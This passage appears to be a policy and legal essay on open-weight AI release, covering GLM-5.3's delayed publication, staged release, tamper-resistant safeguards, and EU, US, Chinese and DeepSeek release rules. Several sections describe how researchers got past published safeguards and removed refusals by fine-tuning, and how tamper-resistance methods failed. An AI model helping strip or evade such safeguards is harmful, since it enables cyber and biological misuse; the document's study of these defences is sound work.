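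Z.ai also opened a public register of software flaws that people had used its models to find. noze's *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* counted 2,436 entries in 269 open-source projects on 18 August, with 1,097 of the entries rated critical or high in severity. Z.ai had disclosed the details of only 53. The security firm Clouditera had submitted 56% of the findings, and university laboratories had submitted many of the others, so the total reflects a large joint effort as well as the model's ability.

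Published accounts of the hardening give little detail. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a news summary, lists systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Of these, only the trained refusals come with the weights. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people would modify or use the model after publication.

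The GLM-5.3 weights came out on 28 August, by most accounts (noze gives 25 August). 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) quotes Li Zixuan of Z.ai as saying that the company had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's cyber abilities. The licence lets almost anyone use, modify and sell the model. Only companies that offer it to others as a hosted service, and whose group revenue exceeds $10 billion in twelve months, must first pass a security review whose scope Z.ai decides. This clause covers a few large cloud companies, which are the users best able to monitor their own customers, but does not apply to a criminal running the model on a rented server. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, came out at about the same time without the clause, and by 2 September people had downloaded it 441,348 times, against 94,403 for the full model.

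### What two weeks can achieve

A delay gives testers time to find out what the model can do, but two weeks is short for this. CAISI (2026) did not have to negotiate for access to GLM-5.2, and it finished its assessment 22 days after Z.ai had published the weights. The main outside assessments of GLM-5.3 all appeared after publication, with CAISI's coming on 17 September. At the end of October the security firm Irregular reported that the model had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The weights had been public for two months when Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own study on 30 October, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports.

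Developers can also use the time to strengthen safeguards. Cornelißen (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3*, the day after the release, that outsiders could not judge what the two weeks had achieved. Some evidence available a month later was not encouraging. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past the published model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the test. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so the comparison suits their employer, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the attacks on it.

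In cybersecurity, the strongest case for delaying a model's release is that defenders can repair software before attackers get the same tool. Anthropic followed this plan in April by giving Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. But finding a flaw is now much faster than fixing it. According to Anthropic's public ledger (2026), the company had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects by 2 November and knew of fixes for 629, about 12%. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes the figures for 22 May as 1,596 reported and 97 fixed.

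In the 164 days between the two dates, maintainers fixed another 532 flaws, an average of roughly 45 every two weeks. Over the same period, Anthropic reported about 300 new ones every two weeks. At the maintainers' pace, clearing the 4,458 reports still without a known fix would take more than three and a half years, even if no new reports arrived.

The estimate is probably too pessimistic. Many of the reports were recent, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws without Anthropic noticing. The company had sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without an independent check, so some may not be real flaws. But a fix protects users only after they install it, as the Firefox attacks by Ament and colleagues showed.

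Stanley (2026), who coordinates security reports for several large projects, wrote in April in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that the projects keep a flaw secret for at most 90 days while they work on it, and that their processes were "bursting at the seams". Z.ai's delay was less than a sixth of that limit. When the weights came out, ten days after noze read the register, fixes for many of the listed flaws had probably not yet been installed by users, and an attacker could run the same model on the same code.

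Closed models had already given defenders some warning. Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, so the two-week delay lengthened that warning by about 7%. The delay's main benefit may have been the precedent it set. A researcher at Concordia AI knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously cited safety as its reason for delaying the publication of weights.

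### Warning and consulting other states

A delay also allows time to warn other countries, which due diligence may require. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles give those countries up to six months to reply. The ICJ's 2025 version of the duty sets no fixed period, but consultation is pointless if the weights are public before a foreign government can review the notice.

Z.ai's announcement gave foreign governments two weeks' warning, which is more than many developers give. Still, the duty to notify belongs to the state, and a product launch leaves out much of what another government would need. A useful notice about a model like GLM-5.3 would contain:

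1. The planned date and form of release, and the hardware needed to run the model.
2. What the model can do after somebody has removed its refusals, compared with the strongest existing open-weight model, and which kinds of attacker would gain most.
3. The types of system at greatest risk, such as browsers or old hospital software.
4. The safeguards in the weights and how often testers got past them.
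5. What the recipients can do to prepare, including which updates to install first and how their own defenders can get access to the hosted model.
6. A contact and a date for replies.

Details of individual unfixed flaws should go only to the people who maintain the software, not in the notice. Some of the governments receiving the notice would have their own hackers, and details shared with nearly two hundred states would leak. Article 14 allows a state to withhold industrial secrets and information vital to its national security, though it must still provide as much information as it can in good faith. This exception would protect the developer's training methods, but it would be a weak justification for concealing that the model builds working exploits.

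Consultation lets the other states raise concerns about a release but not veto it. They might ask for a longer delay, early access for their national computer emergency teams, or a fix to software that their power companies use. Since every country may be at risk, separate talks with each would take too long. A single confidential notice through those emergency teams, with one deadline for everyone, would be more practical.

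### How a delay should end

Critics of staged release can fairly object that a delay has little value if the release will go ahead regardless of what anyone learns in the meantime. Z.ai announced the publication date in advance, and accounts of the announcement mention no test result that would have changed the date. OpenAI did look for misuse of GPT-2, but it never said how much misuse would have stopped the next stage. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that a developer should open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be managed.

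A government could attach two conditions to the publication of a model that is good at hacking. The model's result on the worst-case test would have to stay below a threshold set in advance, and maintainers would need to have fixed the most serious flaws the model had found in widely used software. The second condition needs an exception for maintainers who never answer, so that a few abandoned projects cannot block a release forever. In Anthropic's ledger, 1,452 of the 5,087 reports had not been acknowledged by November. The government should also have a final deadline to either permit publication or give its reasons for refusing, so that a temporary measure does not become a ban by default.

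Leaks are a more serious problem when recipients can download the weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted the files on the message board 4chan, and Meta could not get them back. One careless or dishonest recipient out of thousands is enough to cause a leak, so a government should treat a gated download with many recipients almost like full publication and require that the tests and warnings come first. Vetted testers can usually work on the developer's servers, where they have no file to leak. A thief could still steal the weights from the developer, but every closed model carries that risk.

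### Who gets early access

Restricted access can also be unfair. The developer tends to choose partners it knows, mostly large companies in rich countries, and they get to repair their systems first. Governments can make this worse. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that in June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to citizens. A hospital in Kenya could not have used either to check its network. Even a well-connected defender may be refused help. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 during its breach only after the safeguards on leading American models had blocked its requests.

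This objection has legal weight, because the 2001 articles call for an equitable balance of interests and some of the excluded defenders live in the countries at risk. But it is a stronger argument against choosing only a few partners than against delaying release. Z.ai's hosted model was cheap during the two weeks, so a small firm abroad could use most of it. Publishing the weights doesn't remove the inequality either. Cornelißen lists the full GLM-5.3 at 1,508 gigabytes and the most compressed version at 217, so many of the people publication is supposed to help will still have to rent access. A government that requires a delay should also require the developer to offer affordable early access to foreign emergency teams and the volunteers who maintain important open-source software.

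### When a reasonable state would require staging

Developers have known how to stage a release since 2019, and doing so imposes a fairly small burden. A government needs little more than the legal power to postpone a release. The developer loses some weeks of its lead over competitors, but its customers can use the hosted model in the meantime. Those who need the weights, such as researchers and hospitals with confidential records, have to wait. Staging also has some support in accepted practice, since OpenAI and Anthropic now offer their strongest models to selected partners before a wider release. However, Özcan and colleagues found no common standard in 2025 for when developers should publish weights.

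The effectiveness of a staged release depends on what people can do before the weights are published. They can do a great deal to prepare for cyberattacks, because each important flaw they repair in that time is one fewer for criminals to use. For biological weapons, a few months would allow more testing but not much preparation, since countries need years to develop vaccines and improve their hospitals. If tests showed that a model gave novices serious help with a pathogen, a short delay would be almost useless, and the reasonable course would be to offer only hosted access until somebody found a safeguard that worked.

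A reasonable state would therefore require a staged release when a model clearly exceeds the strongest open-weight models in a dangerous ability, or when tests leave serious doubt about whether it does. Most models would meet neither condition and could be published immediately. For a model like GLM-5.3, the delay should allow time for an independent test, replies from other governments and at least one normal repair period for the worst flaws. The 90 days that software maintainers already use would be a sensible starting point.

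## Safeguards meant to survive modification

When a staged release ends in publication, the only protection left is what the developer built into the weights. The case for ever publishing a model that could help make a biological weapon depends on whether that protection can last. Researchers call a safeguard tamper-resistant if it survives the changes users make to the model. They usually measure this by how many steps of further training the safeguard survives. A step is one small adjustment of the weights in response to a batch of examples.

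### Why refusals are weak

Further training can remove a model's refusals, and *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few steps can be enough. Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with suitable answers, or by rewarding it for refusing such requests. This mostly changes how the model responds and leaves in place what it learned earlier from books, papers and websites. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier team's description of such training as a "wrapper" around the model's underlying abilities.

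Thinking Machines, an American AI company, acknowledges in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that refusals are not a durable safeguard for an open-weight model. Before publishing its Inkling models, the company trained copies to comply with harmful requests and found them no more dangerous than open models already available. This is a sensible way to release a model of moderate ability, but it provides no safeguard for a model that fails the test.

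Researchers have tried three ways of building safeguards that survive modification. A developer can filter hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, try to remove the knowledge after training, or train the finished model further so that dangerous abilities are harder to restore.

### Filtering the training data

The best evidence for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance*, a paper by researchers from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They used all the data for one model and filtered versions for the others.

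A keyword search flagged any document with at least two terms from a list that the team had drawn from 24,453 documents on biology with possible military uses. A small AI classifier could then check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. This took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data, including a good deal of harmless biology.

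The team tested the models on questions about harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. The usual multiple-choice test is unreliable because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that had the model judge each possible answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. On subjects other than biology, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one.

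The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on 305 million tokens of text of the kind they had filtered out. The filtered models still resisted the attack after 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred. Further training on harmless text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid a safeguard the team had applied to another model after training. A company could therefore adapt a filtered model to its own documents without accidentally removing the protection.

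Filtering does not stop a model from using information that somebody supplies with a question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous text, prevented this at first. However, no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the relevant text.

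O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This is fair for a single fact in a summary, but less convincing when the model can search the web for hours, compare dozens of papers and explain the results to a novice. A model without the background knowledge might search badly, as people outside a field tend to, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, published in March 2026, notes that nobody seemed to have tested this in large models.

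The results also may not carry over to the models governments worry about. The *Deep Ignorance* models were small, could not hold a conversation and were weaker than other open models of their size. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that a filter OpenAI tried for gpt-oss was ineffective, and suggests that success may depend on details developers seldom publish, such as how much data they removed.

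*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens from training data, rather than whole documents, became more effective as models grew. This gives some reason for optimism about larger models, but the largest one tested had about 7 billion parameters, and the largest language models have trillions. The trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses, or from a few examples a user provides.

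The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges filtering promising, including for making open-weight models more resistant to tampering, but finds it more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Removing the small share of documents that contain precise scientific facts removes those facts, but a model needs no special knowledge to be insulting or to go along with a harmful request.

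### Removing knowledge after training

Filtering a finished model's training data means training the model again from the start, so many researchers have looked for ways to remove hazardous knowledge from a model that is already trained. In a common version of this approach, called unlearning, the developer adjusts the model's weights until hazardous text produces internal activity that resembles random noise, while also training the model to process harmless text as before.

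The model then does badly on questions about the hazardous subject, though it usually still has the knowledge. Qi and colleagues found that methods said to "unlearn" information often leave it easy to recover. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026) cites evidence that even ordinary training on unrelated material can restore it. O'Brien and colleagues instead mixed false information about biological threats into the training data, hoping that a misinformed model would be harder to correct than an ignorant one. They found no convincing benefit over filtering, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

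*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* instead proposes concentrating hazardous knowledge in one removable part of the model. Many large models are already divided into sections called experts, only a few of which process any given piece of text. If the dangerous knowledge were in a few known experts, the developer could delete them before publication. The developer might also keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted scientists, and would not need to train a second model to do so. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, says that researchers have so far demonstrated similar work on separable modules only at small scale.

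### Training a model to resist change

The third approach tries to protect a safeguard against the attacker's own training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR). The developer first applies a form of unlearning, then repeatedly simulates an attacker retraining the model, each time adjusting the weights so that the simulated attack recovers less. TAR's inventors tested it against 28 attack variations and reported that it could resist up to 5,000 training steps. They called it the first method to prove robust under testing as rigorous as theirs.

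Qi and colleagues undercut the claim in a study released about four months later, in December 2024. They re-examined TAR and an older method, RepNoise, using the published models and largely the original tests. They ran the RepNoise test five times, changing only the random order of the training examples. In two of the settings, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as one that had never had the safeguard. TAR also failed in some repeated runs. The original results were reproducible, but they covered only an attacker who tried once.

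Qi and colleagues asked researchers to say exactly which attacks a safeguard withstands, rather than concluding that the approach was hopeless. They compared this to how safes are rated. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, not that it can never be opened.

Testing has improved since, though it is still patchy. Earlier studies had used such different attacks and measures that their results were hard to compare, so *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of attack. It describes the field as having a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation". According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, the longest resistance that outside testers have confirmed for methods applied after training is only several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to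 damage the model's general knowledge or fluency.

### What an attacker would have to spend

O'Brien and colleagues needed only about 17 hours on two AI chips to run a 10,000-step attack. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the computing cost at about $200. The filtered models still withstood the attack, so breaking them would cost more, but nobody knows how much.

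The post also calculates how quickly a safeguard would weaken. If better hardware alone cuts the cost of an attack by a factor of 1.4 a year, a safeguard that should still cost $10,000 to break in three years must cost about $27,000 to break today. If better training methods raise the yearly factor to 4.2, it must cost more than $700,000 today. The faster rate is extrapolated from uneven progress, so the larger figure is a rough guide at most. Still, the calculation is a good reason to treat these safeguards as a way to delay attacks.

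Computing may not be the attacker's main expense. The test questions and training material that O'Brien and colleagues used cost their creators more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would require scarcer expertise. These requirements could stop a lone amateur, but only one capable group has to succeed, because it can publish the altered model for everyone else to download.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removal burdensome. It leaves open whether they can make it burdensome enough to matter, but says that imperfect measures should together reduce risk substantially. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as the Concordia and Z.ai framework summarises it, calls tamper-resistant training promising but so far hard to achieve robustly. In the opinion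 piece *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel acknowledge such criticisms but think it "far too early to dismiss" these techniques, and want developers to invest more in them. That is a good argument for funding research, but it doesn't make a model safe to publish now.

### Can the law require a technique that is not mature?

Due diligence requires only reasonably available means, and nobody has yet shown that any of these techniques works reliably on the largest models. The standard allows at least three readings of what a state must then do.

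A safeguard can be worth requiring even if it stops only some attackers. Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing an unprotected model would add 100 expected deaths a year, and that an inexpensive safeguard would stop a fifth of the attackers, who would otherwise cause a fifth of the deaths. Requiring it would save 20 expected lives a year, which is ample reason to do so. On one reading, the state has no duty here, because a technique that doesn't reliably work is not an available means. That would have been right about TAR in 2024, when making it compulsory would have damaged useful models in return for protection that soon failed. But the same reading would let a country whose developers did no research go on saying that no technique was ready, even though the International Law Commission expects states to keep up with technology.

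Under another reading, the state must require the best available technique, even if it is imperfect. This fits the principle that some doubt about a measure does not excuse omitting it, and the duty would grow as research improved. Common practice supports only a modest version of this duty. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded models released in 2025. The documentation for six mentioned selecting training data for safety, often in a few sentences, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training.

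A developer could meet this duty in full and still release a very harmful model. In the example, the safeguard prevents 20 deaths, but the release still adds 80 expected deaths. An official requirement might make matters worse if people took compliance as proof of safety.

Under the third reading, which focuses on the danger that remains, the state must prevent publication of any model above a danger threshold if no safeguard holds. Keeping the weights private is already an available means of doing this, and hosted access preserves many of the benefits. The lack of a mature safeguard is therefore a reason not to publish, whereas under the first reading it excuses inaction.

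The Concordia and Z.ai framework comes close to this position. It calls for suspending a release when a model crosses a "red line", and sets the thresholds lower for open weights than for hosted models. The framework is voluntary, but Z.ai is known for publishing weights, and its support suggests that such a limit is workable for a developer of open models. Özcan and colleagues also want stricter conditions for more capable systems, perhaps including the release of some weights only to verified users.

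A threshold can be set too low. Every safeguard can fail, so a government that demanded certainty would ban all capable open models. The threshold should therefore concern grave harm, and officials should measure the model's ability to cause it by worst-case testing after the developer has applied its safeguards.

The second and third readings work best together. The state should require any technique that is affordable and supported by good evidence, then stop publication if the remaining danger is too great. This fits the duty in the Commission's 2001 articles to prevent significant harm or at least minimise the risk. The first reading remains correct for a technique supported only by its inventors' claims. A court deciding whether a safeguard was mature enough to require could ask whether an independent team had confirmed the results on a model of similar size, and how the safeguard affected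 the model's useful abilities.

### A model that could help make a biological weapon

Suppose a developer has a model that, without its refusals, gives novices serious help in making a pathogen, and no comparable model is public. Under the first reading, the state could let the developer publish it with refusals as the only safeguard. That would be hard to defend after *Deep Ignorance*, which showed in August 2025 that a training-data filter that takes little compute might have kept much of the knowledge out of the model.

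The second reading would require the filter, but if a government first sees the model when it is finished, the developer would have to repeat the whole costly training run to comply. To make the duty practical, the government should announce well before training that it will expect filtering in any highly capable model meant for publication. Testing the finished model is more realistic than checking the training data, which the government could not easily do. Cryptographic methods might one day let a developer prove what it left out, but they currently need far too much computing power for large models.

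Biology suits this approach because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific findings. Thinking Machines argues that a model learns laboratory protocols, conditions and reagents from particular documents rather than working them out by general reasoning. The company calls this a hypothesis, and a sufficiently capable model might reconstruct what the filter removed. A vaccine researcher may also need the same virology as an attacker, and would have to use an unfiltered model through hosted access or supply the papers to the published, filtered one.

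Testers should try to retrain the filtered model and also give it a search tool and relevant papers, because that combination defeated every defence in *Deep Ignorance*. If the model no longer gives novices serious help, the state can reasonably allow publication. If it still does, only the third reading prohibits release, and the number of people an epidemic could kill justifies the loss of openness. The prohibition might last for years, until a safeguard passes such tests or countries can contain an outbreak much better.

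### A model that could carry out cyberattacks

The second example is a model that can break into well-defended company networks without help. Filtering is much harder in this case because most of the skill is ordinary programming. A programmer who looks for a flaw to repair it does much of the same work as a criminal who wants to exploit it. A developer can leave collections of malicious software out of the training data, but it can hardly sell a useful coding assistant without training it on code.

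*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method that labels hazardous sentences in the training data with a special marker instead of deleting them. For biology, general text was enough to preserve the model's other knowledge. For cybersecurity, the researchers had to add 4,173 documents from the same field, because harmless security knowledge is so similar to the hazardous kind that the model would otherwise tend to refuse legitimate questions.

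Beam's developers excluded attack programs, malware source code and practical guides to offensive operations from its training data, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). They also trained the model to refuse harmful requests. On 50 hacking challenges from the security firm Irregular, Beam still showed attacking ability that its developers describe as "competent but clearly bounded". The filtering may have limited this ability, or Beam might not have been an outstanding hacker even without it. Only a comparison with an otherwise identical, unfiltered model could show which explanation is right.

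The first reading is therefore more tempting for cyberattacks than for biology. Even so, a state could, without much burden, ask developers to leave practice at finding vulnerabilities out of the models they publish and offer a stronger version to defenders through hosted access. Thinking Machines suspects that some dangerous abilities appear only with training for them, and GLM-5.3 became much better at attacks after Z.ai had it practise finding vulnerabilities. But defenders who need to search their own code offline couldn't use the stronger version, and general progress in models' programming ability might close the gap within a few months.

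Under the second reading, the developer would filter out the malicious software, skip the special practice, train the model to refuse and then publish it. The published model might be only slightly less dangerous. For this kind of model, then, the outcome depends almost entirely on the third reading and where the state sets the threshold. Beam's makers name one kind of harm that could define that threshold: an attack on critical infrastructure that kills people, causes catastrophic economic loss or seriously disrupts essential services. A model that only makes common fraud cheaper would fall below the threshold, though the state might still require a staged release.

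The cyber threshold should also change more readily than the one for biology. The Concordia and Z.ai framework weighs a model's danger against how well society can withstand it, so the same model may be too dangerous to publish one year and acceptable in another. Software firms can repair, within weeks or months, many of the flaws a model exploits. A ban on publishing a cyber-capable model should therefore have a review date, when the government would repeat the attacks against updated systems. If the model could still shut down a hospital network or a power company, the weights should stay private.

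## What governments and developers now require before release

A threshold for withholding weights is easier to defend in court if other governments or companies already use something like it. The ICJ counts non-binding norms and recommended practices as evidence of what a reasonable state does. Existing rules for open weights therefore help set the standard of care, as do companies' own policies to a lesser extent.

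A law that requires developers to test their models is state practice and could help create a customary duty. A company policy shows that a precaution is feasible, although it is not law and the company can usually change it at any time. A government would struggle to convince a court that testing a model without its filters is impractical if a company in its territory routinely does so.

The absence of a practice is weaker evidence of what due diligence requires. In 1928 two American tugs each lost a coal barge in a storm they might have avoided if they had carried working radios and heard the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932) a federal appeals court held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a useful device. The case is American domestic law, although the Trail Smelter arbitrators borrowed from American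 judgments.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union has the clearest binding rules. Its AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Under its recitals, offering a model for direct download counts as placing it on the market. The Act exempts developers who publish under a free and open-source licence from some paperwork, including the technical documentation that others must keep for the authorities. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, whose harmful effects could spread widely.

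Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply to both open and closed models, though protection against theft serves no purpose once anyone can download the model.

The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. According to the recitals, early notice is especially valuable for models the developer plans to publish openly, because compliance is harder to secure after release. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also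 order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a recall would not remove copies already downloaded.

An efficient developer can stay below the line. Researchers usually estimate training computation as six operations for each active parameter and each token of training text. DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024 gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, the model on which it built R1:

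6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is about a third of the threshold. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, but it first has to become aware of the model.

The Act also falls short of the 2001 articles on prevention, which call for prior authorisation, because a developer that has done the required work may publish without the Commission's permission. The Act covers risks to people and markets in the EU, while the no-harm rule protects people in other states. This second difference matters less in practice, since testing whether a model can help with biological weapons protects people in Kenya as well as in France.

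### The Code of Practice and "similarly safe or safer" models

In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and the Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developer. Developers that do not sign must show by other means that they meet the same legal duties.

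The Code's safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Testers must be as skilled as the people who might misuse the model. Safeguards must be robust enough against attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, given how the developer plans to release the model. For open weights, this comes close to requiring worst-case testing, though the Code does not use that term. A signatory may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty.

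Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too. The Code waives this if the developer shows, by comparison with a reference model, that the new model is a "similarly safe or safer model". The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The developer also must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm, or know of any difference in design, abilities or safeguards likely to raise the risk.

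The developer must also know the reference model in detail and have no reasonable grounds to think that model's risks are unacceptable. A company therefore could not skip outside testing by showing that its model was no worse than a rival's dangerous one. It probably could not use its own hosted model as the reference for a downloadable version either, because the downloadable version lacks the server's filters and so has different safeguards.

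The Code also exempts a model from the security commitments if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download. Those commitments exist largely to stop theft, and a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. The exemption concerns only how well a company guards the model's files, so it does not settle whether the company may publish them.

The Code's timetable suits hosted models better than open ones. A signatory should send the Commission a report on the model before placing it on the market, but if it sends an interim report by then, it may deliver the full one up to 15 working days later. Officials who found a problem in the full report could still have the provider correct a hosted model, but not the copies of an open model that others had already downloaded.

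### The United States

American federal law puts no comparable duty on developers. The government's 2026 arrangement for reviewing new models before release is voluntary and reportedly leaves out open-weight models. Under the no-harm rule, that exclusion is backwards, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. CAISI examines open models, but it assessed GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 after their weights were already public.

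Federal policy also encourages open-weight models. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made this a national aim, partly so that other countries would build on American models.

California has gone further than the federal government. A law it enacted in September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report on their risk assessments by the time they release a new frontier model. International law attributes the conduct of a country's states or provinces to the country itself, so the United States could cite California's law as evidence of its own diligence. However, the law is about disclosure and gives California no general power to hold back a dangerous release.

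Congress has paid more attention to Chinese open models than to American ones. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they called the trend a security risk and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want the United States to build up its own open models.

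The report is a recommendation by two committee chairs and changes no law. It also addresses the risk to organisations that use Chinese models, rather than the risk of misuse by others. A ban on using those models in federal contracts would protect American organisations that might otherwise adopt them, but it would not stop a criminal in a third country from downloading the same file, and it would not apply to weights published in California.

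### China

China's government has been an important supporter of open weights. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief, Meinhardt and Nong (2025) judged that this support contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open models, along with other factors. They saw no guarantee that the support would continue.

China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does, but its main rules on generative AI concern services. The interim measures that took effect in August 2023 apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Some of these companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public. They cover services like DeepSeek's chatbot, but publishing model weights for download does not itself trigger them.

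New legislation may close this gap. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to 凤凰网's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such standards could cover the publication of finished models, though the announcement alone does not show that they will. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, TC260, a national standards committee, already recommends that open-source developers and communities strengthen their rules on disclosing risks and state clearly which uses they prohibit.

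China's most detailed limits on open weights come from companies. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news site 观察者网, reports that Alibaba and Tencent recently announced measures to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, because of the risks of publishing weights. DeepSeek has gone further and described when it would not publish weights at all.

### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December

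DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. It reaffirmed that it would keep publishing weights and said it did not regard openness itself as a risk. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that the company now decides separately whether to offer a model on its servers and whether to publish the weights, so approval for one does not count as approval for the other.

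The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, almost the same list as in the EU's Code. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) describes three questions that DeepSeek asks in each area: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The second question matters less for open weights, because users can retrain the model to change its tendencies.

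DeepSeek then compares the model with two reference sets, one made up of the strongest models anyone can download and the other of leading models behind a controlled interface. It grades each risk area separately, so a model with a modest overall ranking can still face restrictions because it is unusually good at hacking. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, gives the fullest account of the three tiers:

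| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading controlled models | Red-line analysis, strict mitigation, testing without filters, consideration of a staged release, committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the leading controlled models | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis that leaves a documented safety margin |

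DeepSeek takes its red lines, the outcomes it treats as unacceptable, from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The analysis covers where people will run the model, who might misuse it and which of its abilities would make the harm possible. For L2 models, DeepSeek prioritises mitigations that keep working after release, which sensibly favours filtered training data over filters on a server.

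According to 程, DeepSeek also commits to recording how severe and likely it estimates each harm to be, how uncertain the estimate is and why, and what the model adds to the risk, both by itself and cumulatively. 凤凰网 reports that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability.

### Running a model through the policy

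Suppose DeepSeek wants to publish a hypothetical model called Kestrel. The company's testers switch off the server's filters and give Kestrel and the reference models the same tests in each risk area, scored out of 100.

| Risk area | Kestrel | Strongest open-weight model | Leading controlled model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 50 | 75 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 45 | 55 | 70 | L1 |
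| Harmful manipulation | 48 | 52 | 60 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 44 | 58 | L1 |

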